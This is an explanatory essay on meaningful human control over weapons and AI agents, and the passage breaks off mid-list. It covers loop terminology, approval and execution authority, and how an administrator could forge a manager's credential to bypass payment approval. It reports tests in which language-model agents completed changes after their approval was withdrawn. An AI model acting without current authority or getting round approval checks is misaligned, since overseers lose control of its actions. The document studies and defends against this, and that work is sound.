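# Meaningful Human Control: Decision Points and Sustained Operation

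## What meaningful human control means, and where in time it is placed

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep real authority over automated systems, not just a formal role. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once somebody has switched them on. The philosopher Wood (2026) describes its spread to medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence in general. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) points out that states have never agreed on a definition. Most people who use the phrase want to avoid leaving a person in charge of a machine in name only, but they disagree about whether control has to happen when somebody approves a particular action or for as long as the machine runs.

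### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would always operate under human control. His ministry's doctrine was less strict. A 2011 note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal provided the controlling system weighed the legal principles properly.

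The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared a month after the minister's statement, in *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British campaign group that works on law and policy to prevent harm from weapons. The group objected that "human control", left unexplained, did not settle whether the aircraft in the doctrine note was acceptable. It asked that (1) the operator and planners have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, (2) a human start the attack by a positive action, and (3) the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome. It also tied control to the individual attack. The group accepted that anyone launching a weapon would set some parameters for its mission, but did not think this was enough. Although one attack might cover several objects, control would stop being meaningful once a weapon carried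 out a series of attacks that each needed their own timely consideration.

The argument then moved to Geneva, to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. France, which chaired their meeting in November 2013, proposed talks on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Article 36's *Media advisory*, and the first meeting of experts followed in May 2014. Many states there welcomed the phrase. But *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so that the phrase could equally mean control over a weapon system, or over its critical functions such as selecting targets. A person can decide on an individual attack at a particular time, but control over a weapon system, which may be in service for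 decades, has to be more like a standing condition.

(Delegates in Geneva now prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as a new label for much the same idea. The origin has blurred as well: Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, at one point credit the concept to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who gave it a theory in 2018, five years after Article 36 had put it into circulation.)

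### What the adjective rules out

The standard example of human involvement without meaningful control is a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. It appears in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for the Geneva delegates, and in Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), where the person sits in a room with a light bulb. A human fires the weapon each time, yet nobody would call this meaningful control. In their 2016 briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 derive the whole requirement from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that pressing a button at a computer's prompting, without clarity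 or awareness, does not count as control.

That leaves a wide range of possibilities in between, which the word "meaningful" does not narrow. Article 36 (2016) acknowledged that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have needed just as much defining. The group preferred "meaningful" because it is general and suggests human meaning rather than something bureaucratic. Horowitz and Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, worried that an undefined phrase would become a platitude that seemed to resolve the problem. Their own version requires that operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons; that they have enough information to ensure their actions are lawful; and that designers, testers and trainers have done the work that makes effective control possible.

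Horowitz and Scharre reached their definition partly by rejecting a stricter one. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another campaigning body, had demanded that a commander have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to any change since the attack was planned, have enough time to deliberate, and be able to call the attack off quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have used weapons without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be called back. In their view, a trained operator who launches a missile that cannot be called back still controls it, because the operator understands how it will behave. They add that at least 30 countries have automatic defences against incoming missiles and rockets, where people choose the rules, switch the system on and supervise it, but do not press a button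 for each target.

DiNapoli compares four well-known definitions and finds that only Horowitz and Scharre's does not require an ability to intervene. The disagreement is largely about when control must be exercised. If control can be complete at launch, it depends on the quality of one decision, but if it must last until impact, someone must be able to act on what happens in between. The catapult example is a good argument against requiring intervention when the interval is a few seconds. It is weaker for a machine that runs all day, because what the operator knew at the start goes out of date. Horowitz and Scharre themselves include real-time supervision, with the option of switching the system off, in their description of how people control defensive systems.

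### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the debate uses older terms, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives their usual definitions for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and apply force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so by itself while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does so without any human input or interaction.

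These labels describe a person's position in a process, but not how well the person fills it. DiNapoli remarks that someone can be in the loop awake or asleep. Human Rights Watch gives the example of the Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, a gun that shoots down incoming rounds over military bases. Its operator must certify the target almost instantly if the gun is to hit anything, and the organisation quotes an estimate that the operator has half a second to override it. Although certifying the target sounds like having a human in the loop, the organisation counts weapons with such limited supervision as out of the loop, whatever their formal design. This correction is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about the quality of supervision that the definitions do not contain.

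Even whether a human is in the loop or on it depends on where one draws the loop. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if it is drawn around driving, but on the loop if it is drawn around speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in both cases. Weapons that act on an earlier order cause the same confusion. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The American lawyer James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine.

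The labels also do not measure duration. A person is on the loop whether they supervise a weapon for ten minutes or ten hours. In its 2016 paper, Article 36 treated duration as part of control. It argued that when two environments are equally complex, a larger area or a longer operation means less control, because people and objects come and go unpredictably or the commander's aims change. UNIDIR considered a time limit, after which the machine would return to direct control or need redeploying, but asked whether systems would simply reactivate automatically each time the limit ran out.

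### Permission, power, intervention, responsibility

Liu and Xu insist that meaningful control requires more than the right to operate a system; it combines understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. A single soldier with a rifle judges that a shot is within orders, can hold fire until the last instant, pulls the trigger, and answers for the result. With an automated system, different people may do each of these things, and some may be done by no one.

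Permission, or authorisation, is a decision that an action, or a class of actions, is allowed. Execution authority is the power to cause the action, and a machine can have it whether or not anyone has permitted its use. South Korea began testing a sentry robot, the SGR-1, in the Demilitarized Zone in 2010. It detects people by heat and motion, and at the time of the Human Rights Watch report it could not fire without a human command, although an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. A commander could withdraw permission by forbidding that mode, but the robot would still have the capacity until an engineer removed it.

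The ability to intervene means that somebody can still refuse, change or stop the action. This ability can be lost while the other elements of control remain. For example, a person who launches a missile that nobody can recall has permitted and caused the launch and will answer for it, but can no longer intervene.

Finally, responsibility can fall on people who had little power. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Steering had passed inadvertently from one station on the bridge to another, and the confused crew was trying to get it back. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. As DiNapoli recounts, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, yet nobody who developed or deployed the system is known to have faced consequences.

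### A patrol from 08:00 to 20:00

In an invented case, a navy closes the water outside a harbour and sends unmanned boats to patrol it. The boats may stop any vessel that enters, using force if it will not turn back. At 08:00 the duty officer, who is competent, rested and well briefed, checks the chart, the weather, the expected traffic and the rules on force, and activates the patrol. At 20:00 the boats are still operating under that decision when they close in on a small vessel. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the officer went home at 16:00, it is dark, and the fishing fleet is coming back. The relief officer has a recall button but has not seen the morning's briefing.

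At 08:00 the officer controlled whether the patrol began, where it would go and under what rules, but not the encounter with the small vessel, which was then tied up elsewhere. The officer permitted a class of actions and gave the boats the power to carry them out. At 20:00 the permission still stands, since nobody has withdrawn it, and the boats still have that power. The ability to intervene has passed to the relief officer, who can press the button but has little information on which to decide. Responsibility is harder to assign, because the morning officer's name is in the log but the relief officer is on duty. A human has been on the loop all day, so the loop label has not changed.

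Whether this amounts to meaningful control depends on which account of control one uses. Decision-point accounts place control mainly in people authorising particular actions, while sustained-control accounts place it mainly in a relation between people and the system that holds throughout the operation. Many authors draw on both. Roff, for instance, wants a human to give an order between attacks, and also wants the system to adapt when the user's goal changes.

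Someone who holds a decision-point account would look for the decision behind the use of force against this vessel. The activation at 08:00 had the information, positive act and accountable person that Article 36 asked for in 2013. But the officer was approving a patrol. Nobody who knows anything about the small vessel has permitted force against it, and the officer's good judgement in the morning does not replace that permission. So although the start of the patrol was under control, this action is not unless a person now looks at the vessel and approves or refuses force. The boats should hold off and call the relief officer, who needs enough information and time to be able to refuse. A lot depends on what a single decision can cover. If the whole twelve hours count as one attack, the morning's approval covers the vessel, but Article 36 warned in 2016 against stretching the word "attack"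 in this way. Wood, who rejects the demand for a decision on every attack, would let the morning's decision cover more, provided the officer had set narrow limits on place, time and type of target. He compares this to a thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning. If the room is later too cold for a sick visitor, the thermostat was still under control all along, and the owner failed to think ahead.

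On a sustained-control account, the question at 20:00 is whether what the boats do still depends on what the people in charge have reason to want. Suppose the navy reopened the water at noon. If the boats would then have let vessels through, because the change reached them through their own sensors or an informed officer, the patrol can be under control at 20:00 even though nobody approved this particular stop. If they would not have, control lapsed at noon and was absent even while the boats met no one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose theory Wood summarises and disputes, call this dependence on human reasons "tracking". Their second condition, "tracing", requires that at least one person understands the system and can properly answer for what it does. On this view, a new approval at 20:00 does not repair much by itself, because a relief officer who has not heard that the water is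 open again may well press "yes". The activation at 08:00 still matters, but it starts a job that lasts all day. Somebody has to watch whether the reasons for the patrol still hold, pass on what they know at 16:00, and keep the recall link working.

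## Authorising a particular action

When the harbour boats call the relief officer about the small vessel, the officer reaches a decision point, a moment at which a person can permit, refuse or change a particular action before it takes effect. How much control this gives the officer depends on what a "yes" or "no" does, because approval is only one of several steps between an idea and its effect.

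### From proposal to effect

Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, separate five steps that descriptions of automated systems often run together. The three work for a security company in Chengdu, China, and write mostly about payments, digital signatures and connected devices. In an invented company that uses a software agent to pay its suppliers, the steps would look like this:

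1. The agent proposes to pay a supplier €40,000.
2. The company permits the payment. A policy service, which is a program holding the company's payment rules, checks the amount and the supplier, and a finance manager approves this particular payment.
3. Another program turns the approved request into a command.
4. The command reaches the bank connector, the link to the bank, which can still reject it. Wu and colleagues call this an attempt.
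5. The money leaves the account, or it does not.

A person can take any of the first four steps. An employee can write the request, a manager can approve it, a clerk can type the instruction, and someone at the bank can phone back before letting it through. Nobody directly controls the fifth step, the payment itself, though people can try to get the money back afterwards. One program may also take several steps at once, as when an agent with the bank password proposes, commands and attempts a payment in a single call, with no person in between.

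The second step involves two different powers. A rule can permit a payment that nobody has looked at, while an approval permits one particular payment. Neither guarantees that the money will move, because the bank may still reject the command. A refusal blocks only the route it governs. If a manager refuses a request in the normal queue but the company keeps an emergency payment screen, the payment could still be made through that screen.

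Autonomous weapons change the order of the five steps. According to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), written for the treaty talks, their key feature is that sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place of a strike after the human decision. The person therefore gives permission before there is a particular proposal to permit. This happened at 08:00 in the harbour, and a call at 20:00 would restore the usual order.

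### Why the individual attack

Part of the case for deciding on each attack follows from what Article 36 thought an operator should know. Its 2013 list includes the surroundings, the likely effects, the aims of the mission and the reason a person or system has suggested a particular object as a target. Commanders can know the aims in advance, but they cannot know why a system has picked out an object that it has yet to detect. Anyone who accepts the list therefore accepts that part of the decision must be made after the system has detected the object.

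Article 36's deeper argument concerns the law of war, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The group points out that nobody can say where harm becomes excessive, so applying the rule takes moral judgement as well as calculation. It adds that the law has force because people repeatedly choose to comply when they could do otherwise. A machine without that freedom would not be choosing to comply, and hardly anyone would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the law.

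This is a good argument for having people make the judgement, but it supports a separate judgement for each attack only to the extent that the relevant facts differ between attacks. They differ little for guns that protect ships against missiles. Article 36 reports the usual justification for such weapons, which is that the operator understands the sensors, and controls where and for how long they run. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits, though it did not reject the justification outright. The argument is weaker still for payments, because a company can write a rule in advance, such as "No more than €40,000, and only to suppliers we already use". Checking each payment is then mainly a way to catch mistakes.

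Article 36 now claims less for its own phrase, "meaningful human control". At the UN talks in 2025 it called the phrase an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations to give it substance, as reported in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini had already proposed some such obligations.

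### Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) start by identifying three jobs for the human. They hold that control is meaningful only if people can do all three.

One role of the person who authorises an attack is to prevent failures, as a "fail-safe actor". Researchers trying to fool image-recognition programs have made them classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, mistakes that people do not make. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore argue that a weapon could outperform soldiers on average and still make disastrous errors that a soldier would have avoided. An operator who sees only the label "ostrich" cannot catch such an error, so Amoroso and Tamburrini also want systems to give operators understandable information and the reasons for each proposed target, and want training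 to cover the ways the systems fail.

The human is also there to bear accountability. Conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge. If the weapon chose the target, a commander can plead that nobody could have foreseen the choice, and the engineers can plead that they played only a small part. A person who decided on this target, knowing what it was, has no such defence. (Responsibility is harder to place when the harm comes from many acts and not from one.)

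The remaining job is to exercise moral agency. Amoroso and Tamburrini take up the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that when a weapon launches an attack by itself, in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful. Susanne Burri disagrees, arguing that a robot following its program is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that Burri reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. If Sparrow is right, no improvement in machines could make the human decision unnecessary. On Burri's view, the remaining reasons for requiring it depend on how well machines and people perform, and on how courts assign blame. Sparrow's argument has no obvious counterpart for payments, where nobody's life is at stake.

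To turn these jobs into rules, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most to least human control:

- Level 1: a person selects and engages targets and starts any attack.
- Level 2: a program suggests targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
- Level 3: a program selects targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
- Level 4: a program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can override it.
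- Level 5: a program selects targets and attacks on the basis of goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

The default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions in the form of if-then rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be enough for weapons that only defend against objects, such as incoming shells. Level 3 might be enough when commanders have chosen the targets in advance, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be enough for attacks on people where no civilians are present, as on the high seas, since someone could still check whether an enemy had surrendered or was wounded. More human control would be needed if the weapon can learn, act in a swarm or circle for hours in search of a target.

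When most people speak of human approval, they mean approving a target that a machine has picked, which falls below the default on this scale. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the person to choose between possibilities, not just accept or reject one. In the harbour, a relief officer who saw the message "Hostile vessel. Approve force?" would be at level 3, while one who saw the radar picture and the options of hailing, following, blocking or firing would be closer to level 2. Like the loop labels, the scale does not measure how well the person does the job, and the duties on information and training are meant to make up for that.

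Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the choice of target still traces back to a person. Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the boundary with missiles that need no guidance after launch. If an operator fires several at a line of tanks that people have already identified, this counts as level 1 even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because one human decision covers all the tanks. The British Brimstone missile can also search for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator marks out. The operator has to believe that there are valid targets in the box, since the missile cannot wait for them to appear, but the missile makes the final selection. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not make an exception for it. The Royal Air Force had an earlier Brimstone modified so that a person could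 pick the target with a laser, because the missile could work only in its autonomous mode, which did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject, for the same reason, a Dutch proposal that commanders exercise sufficient control when they plan an attack. They accept that this may work for targets whose position is known in advance, but it does not work for the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. In that time, civilians may appear or the enemy may move a radar next to a school. They object that the human decision made during planning, though often careful, comes too early to take account of the particular case.

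### The cost of waiting for a person

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, grants that a requirement of positive authorisation would amount to meaningful human control. The trouble, on this view, is that it throws away the advantage of autonomy, which lies in removing human thinking from a step where it is slow and prone to error. Trabucco also doubts the rest of Article 36's list. The law of war already obliges commanders to inform themselves before an attack, and accountability comes afterwards, so it does not affect what the weapon does. (The last point seems too quick. People who know that they will have to answer for an attack may take more care before it.)

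Trabucco imagines a drone that alerts its operators that an enemy vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. With one second left and the operator still deciding, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco argues that asking whether the operator had control is the wrong question, because people can build control into a weapon long before those last fifteen seconds. In this case, the developers set the limits on the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner allowed it to strike by itself in remote areas.

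The point about earlier stages is sound, but the story counts against opposing authorisation. If the drone had needed a "yes", it would not have fired and the six people would have lived, though the operator would have lost a chance to hit the vehicle, which is a real drawback.

How much of autonomy's benefit is lost by waiting for authorisation also depends on what the weapon is for. Against an incoming shell, autonomy is valuable for its speed, and a gun that waits for approval is useless. Amoroso and Tamburrini make their level 4 exception for such cases. A weapon that searches for nine hours is valuable mainly because it does not get tired. It could search on its own for almost all of that time and involve a person only for the last minute, provided the communications link holds, so "negates" is too strong a word for what authorisation does to autonomy's benefit here. Amoroso and Tamburrini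 also count the delay as a benefit, because it ties the tempo of attacks to human reaction times and makes it less likely that opposing machines will set off a conflict that nobody intended.

American policy has generally leaned towards Trabucco's view. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, which concerns how far a system depends on a person while it operates, from indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust its performance. The US directive on autonomous weapons relies largely on indirect control, through design and testing. A US delegation in Geneva defended this approach by arguing that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends has control but exercises hardly any judgement, and that people can put their judgement into effect through automation. Yet under the same directive, weapons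 should be designed to break off an engagement or ask a human for further input when they cannot complete it as their operators intended. This approach therefore keeps decision points, but only for cases the designers could not settle.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes a position between the two. It would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop but accept, under restrictive conditions, some that a human only supervises. Most people in this debate want a human decision on some shots but not all, and they disagree about which actions differ enough from one another to need separate decisions.

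### Who can make the action happen

Both sides of that dispute assume that requiring approval prevents an action from happening without it. Wu and colleagues offer a method for checking this, based on execution authority. A group of parties has execution authority over an action if it can bring the action about, permitted or not, without needing a decision from anyone outside the group.

To find such groups, the analyst lists every route by which the action could come about. The list must include routes that begin by changing the system, for instance through an update, a password reset or a maintenance mode. For each route w, the analyst then writes down the set of parties whose contributions the route needs, Req(w). A group X has execution authority if it contains all the parties that at least one route needs:

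Req(w) ⊆ X for some feasible route w.

A minimal sufficient coalition is a group that can cause the action and contains no smaller group that can. To find the minimal coalitions, the analyst crosses out any set that contains another of the sets.

A "party" here is whatever falls under common control, rather than an individual person or machine. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a company releases a payment when two out of three approvers agree. If a single identity department can recover the credentials of all three, it can supply both required approvals itself, so the approvers count as one party.

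The company with the €40,000 invoice shows how the method works. In the ordinary route, the finance manager signs the request with a digital credential, the policy service checks the signature and the rules, and the bank connector accepts the command. The route needs

{manager, policy service, connector},

and no two of the three can make the payment without the third. On paper, human approval is indispensable.

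The company also has an administrator, who can change the policy service and can issue a new credential when the manager loses a phone. These are ordinary powers that somebody has to have. But the administrator could issue a credential in the manager's name, sign with it, install a version of the policy service that lets the payment through, and send the command. This route needs only

{administrator, connector}.

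Neither set contains the other, so both are minimal sufficient coalitions. Only one includes the manager, so the manager is dispensable. The other can move the money while the manager is asleep, and the record will show the manager's signature.

Whether the policy service counts as a separate party is debatable, because the administrator can rewrite it. If the analyst counts it as the administrator's, the ordinary route needs {manager, administrator, connector}. That set contains the smaller coalition {administrator, connector}, so it is no longer minimal, and the manager no longer appears in any minimal coalition. The choice between the two versions depends on who the analyst judges to really control the policy service, and Wu and colleagues recommend working through both when people disagree.

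The connector appears in every coalition, but if it accepts any command with a valid signature and a pass from the policy service, the administrator can get any command through by producing both. Wu and colleagues therefore test separately whether a party earlier in the chain can change a safeguard's rules, supply all the inputs it needs to approve an action, switch it off or bypass it. A safeguard can fail one of these tests and still appear in every coalition, so a long list of necessary parties does not by itself show that a system is safe.

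Execution authority is a capability, and an honest administrator may never use it. The manager's refusal still protects against a forged invoice or a mistake by the agent, but not against the administrator or a thief who has the administrator's password. The company could fix this by having the bank keep its own copy of the manager's public key and replace it only after meeting the manager in person. Every route on the list, including the administrator's, would then need the manager as well.

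Wu and colleagues applied the method to their own company's signing device and got a similar result. In their model, a signature ordinarily needs five parties: the computer that sends the command, a user, an online service, a chip that checks the request and a chip that signs it. They found that the computer could overwrite the certificates the device uses to check the user's and the service's signatures. After that, the computer and the two chips were enough, and the user and the service, whose job was to authorise the signature, were no longer needed. The computer still could not sign alone. Outsiders cannot check this finding because the firmware is not public, though a company has little reason to invent an unflattering result about its own product. The general method does not depend on the device. Its main weakness is that it covers only the routes the analyst knows about, and missing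 one, such as a maintenance port, can change the result.

The method gives decision-point accounts a test missing from Article 36's demand for a "positive action", since a person may take a positive action every time without affecting whether the thing happens. Amoroso and Tamburrini use nearly the same test, borrowing the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control. A commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if the commander gave a particular order and would not occur if the commander did not. The finance manager does not meet the second condition. The relief officer might not meet it either, if a technician ashore can load new rules that let the boats use force without a call.

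### An hour later

If the company has made its repair, no payment can go out without the manager's approval. The manager can now actually block a payment, reviews each invoice individually, and is recorded as having approved it. That may be enough control for a transfer that goes out within seconds, provided the manager has the time and knowledge to refuse and still reads each request after approving many others.

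Wu and colleagues' list of minimal coalitions changes when a new credential or rule alters who can act, but it does not reflect new information about whether a payment should go ahead. Suppose the manager approves the invoice at 14:00, and the bank sends its payments in a batch at 15:00. If the supplier tells the purchasing department at 14:20 that it cannot deliver the goods, the list is the same at 15:00 as it was at 14:00. The analysis also treats each payment as a separate action, so forty payments that together empty the account would produce forty correct answers, none of which covers their combined effect.

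The manager could still stop the transfer at 14:59 if the bank allows it, but only after hearing about the message. Someone has to connect an email in purchasing with a payment in the queue, and that person does not have to belong to any group that can make the payment happen.

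## Keeping an authorisation valid while a system runs

An approval is stale if its grounds have changed since it was given. The finance manager's approval of the €40,000 invoice was sound at 14:00 but stale by 15:00, because the supplier could no longer deliver. A longer gap between a decision and its effect leaves more time for this to happen. Software agents make long gaps common, since an agent may read an approval, spend hours preparing the work and only then act.

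### A claim that grew

The main example in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) comes from insurance. A software agent may approve claims below $5,000 without asking a senior employee, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the money goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which needs senior approval. The agent made no mistake, and it may still approve claims below $5,000. But if the payment program checks only whether the file contains an approval, it will pay the claim without senior approval.

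Checking the amount again just before payment would catch this, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge. Their other example is harder to catch. An insurer is considering a commercial property worth $8.2 million, and a program has found three exceptions to the insurer's guidelines. A senior underwriter reviews all three and approves the policy. Before the policy takes effect, an inspector reports a fourth exception. The file still holds a valid approval from the right person, and no figure has crossed a limit. But the underwriter weighed only three of the four exceptions, and a program can detect this only if it has a record of what the underwriter reviewed.

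### Recording the grounds

The remedy is to separate an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from an allowance, which is permission to go ahead now. A program called the controller issues the allowance and can cancel it. With the insurance claim, it would work like this:

1. When the agent approves the claim, the controller stores everything the decision relied on, including the amount, the $5,000 limit, the agent's authority, the evidence and the version of the company's policy.
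2. Every new event goes into a log that nobody can rewrite. When the $7,200 estimate arrives, the controller finds that the amount was one of the stored grounds and cancels the allowance.
3. The controller applies the rules again to the new amount. They require senior review, so the payment waits.
4. Immediately before any payment, the program that holds the payment credentials checks that the allowance is still current. The system must process this check and the payment together, so that no relevant event can slip in between.

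An event that changes none of the stored grounds, such as a new phone number for the customer, does not affect the allowance. If the estimate fell back to $4,800, the old allowance would not become valid again, and the controller would have to decide again.

The controller needs to monitor the grounds for a permission as well as the permission itself. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) distinguishes withdrawn permissions from permissions whose object has been revised. In its tests, a program that blocked only withdrawn permissions passed every cancellation test but failed every test in which the object changed in the meantime. Nobody withdrew permission in either of the two insurance examples, so such a program would have allowed both actions.

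The controller's accuracy then depends on the list of grounds. If the list omits something relevant, an outdated approval can stay in force, and if it includes everything in the file, the controller will keep cancelling valid allowances. Bhadane and colleagues tested the second problem on five invented cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events. A controller that treated every change as relevant made 74 repeat decisions and cancelled five allowances for no reason, while one with a proper list did neither. However, the same people wrote both the cases and the lists. An insurer would have to work out which of its thousands of data fields each decision relies on, and the controller would still miss a change that was reported by phone and never logged.

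### The 42-case replay

Bhadane and colleagues also tested the controller on 42 scripted cases, 27 with a built-in failure and 15 without, using no live AI model. They compared it with a version that judges each proposal only once.

In 15 cases an approval became invalid after the system had issued it. The controller identified all 15, while the comparator identified none. The controller held 14 of the actions before they went out. In the remaining case, the approval became invalid after the action had gone out but before it took effect, so the system had to compensate for it afterwards.

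That zero was certain before the replay began, because a program that never re-checks cannot detect that an approval has lapsed. The replay therefore illustrates the mechanism and confirms that it works as designed. It does not prove that the controller would be effective in a real insurance company, or that it is better than an ordinary program that applies the current rules just before payment. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that such a program could catch many of the same changes.

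The figures on wrongly executed actions and referrals are more informative, although they come from the same scripts. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect under the comparator and one under the controller. But the controller referred 14 of the 43 actions to a person, compared with 5 under the comparator. It also delayed one sound payment because the amount had changed, even though the new amount was within the same limit. These figures don't show whether a claims department could give nearly three times as many referrals proper attention.

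### What agents do when an approval lapses

An agent could in principle notice that its approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with five language models. The agents had 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a ticket, and were instructed to make the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agents were told nothing, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which they completed the task without authority.

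| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's filter against cyber misuse refused some of the requests.)

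The three stronger models nearly always stopped when told of a withdrawal, but only GPT regularly checked on its own initiative. The first column is a little unfair to the agents, because in 22 of the 36 runs they had no way to find out. In the other 14, they could have discovered the change with their ordinary reading tools, but GPT still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9. An agent's willingness to obey a withdrawal therefore gives little protection unless something reliably notifies the agent.

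Santos-Grueiro's own solution has the service that makes the change, rather than the agent, check the authorisation. When it makes the change, the service must find one complete and current justification for exactly this action. The justification must be a single complete one because a careless service could otherwise combine parts of different approvals. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. Somebody edits the ticket, and the manager approves the change to version 8 but then withdraws the second approval. The service could find a live approval (the first) and a correct version number (from the second) and let the change through, although no live approval covers version 8.

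In the tests, this protected route let no unauthorised change through, but that result was guaranteed because the tests used the same rule to block changes and to score the results. The route also has a gap when the approval and the data belong to different services. In that case, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that expires after a set time. If the owner withdraws the approval before then, the reservation still works.

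The problem occurs outside the laboratory. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for three agent products in which the product did something that its approval did not cover. In five, something had changed after the approval. One product, for example, would run a script that the user had approved even if somebody had since rewritten it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the product did. Re-checking the grounds for approval would not have helped in those cases, because the fault lay in matching the approval to the action.

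### Usage control

Computer scientists described continuing checks long before software agents needed them. In the classic model of access control, a table lists who may do what to which file. The system consults it before access begins, and the right lasts until somebody revokes it. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, objected that this leaves out what happens during long periods of use. They proposed "usage control", in which a system can check again during use and end it at once if it is no longer allowed.

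A decision in Park and Sandhu's model can depend on three kinds of grounds. Authorisations concern properties of the user and the object, such as a security clearance. Obligations are actions the user must take, such as keeping an advertisement open. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack. The system can check each of these before or during use. Use can also change the grounds. For example, listening to music charged by the hour reduces a prepaid balance. Park and Sandhu noted that systems rarely checked for revocation during use, though this was the obvious application of ongoing checks.

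Usage control suits a patrol or a music subscription better than a payment, because a payment takes an instant and the long interval comes before it. The agent may also still have the right to use the payment tool when the decision to pay a particular claim is no longer valid. Bhadane and colleagues, who build on Park and Sandhu, therefore attach the continuing check to the individual decision.

A less demanding method is to let permissions expire after a set time. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites an analysis by Parakhin showing that the number of unauthorised operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the lifetime of the permission. If a permission can outlive its withdrawal by 60 seconds, a clerk who makes one change every 20 seconds can make three improper changes, while an agent that makes 50 a second can make 3,000. Limiting a permission to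 a number of operations, after which the system must check again, caps the unauthorised operations at the same number whatever the agent's speed.

Permissions also expire after a set time, though they should expire when the task ends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission may outlast the task or run out in the middle of it. Shorter lifetimes reduce the time a permission stays active after the task but make it more likely to expire midway. They also produce more approval requests, and people who tire of these tend to grant broad permissions that the system saves.

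### An order under version 41

Systems that re-check can still re-check the wrong thing. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates four questions that designers tend to merge:

- Is this particular request, with these details, allowed under the agent's present authority?
- Is the general authority under which the system allowed it still the current one?
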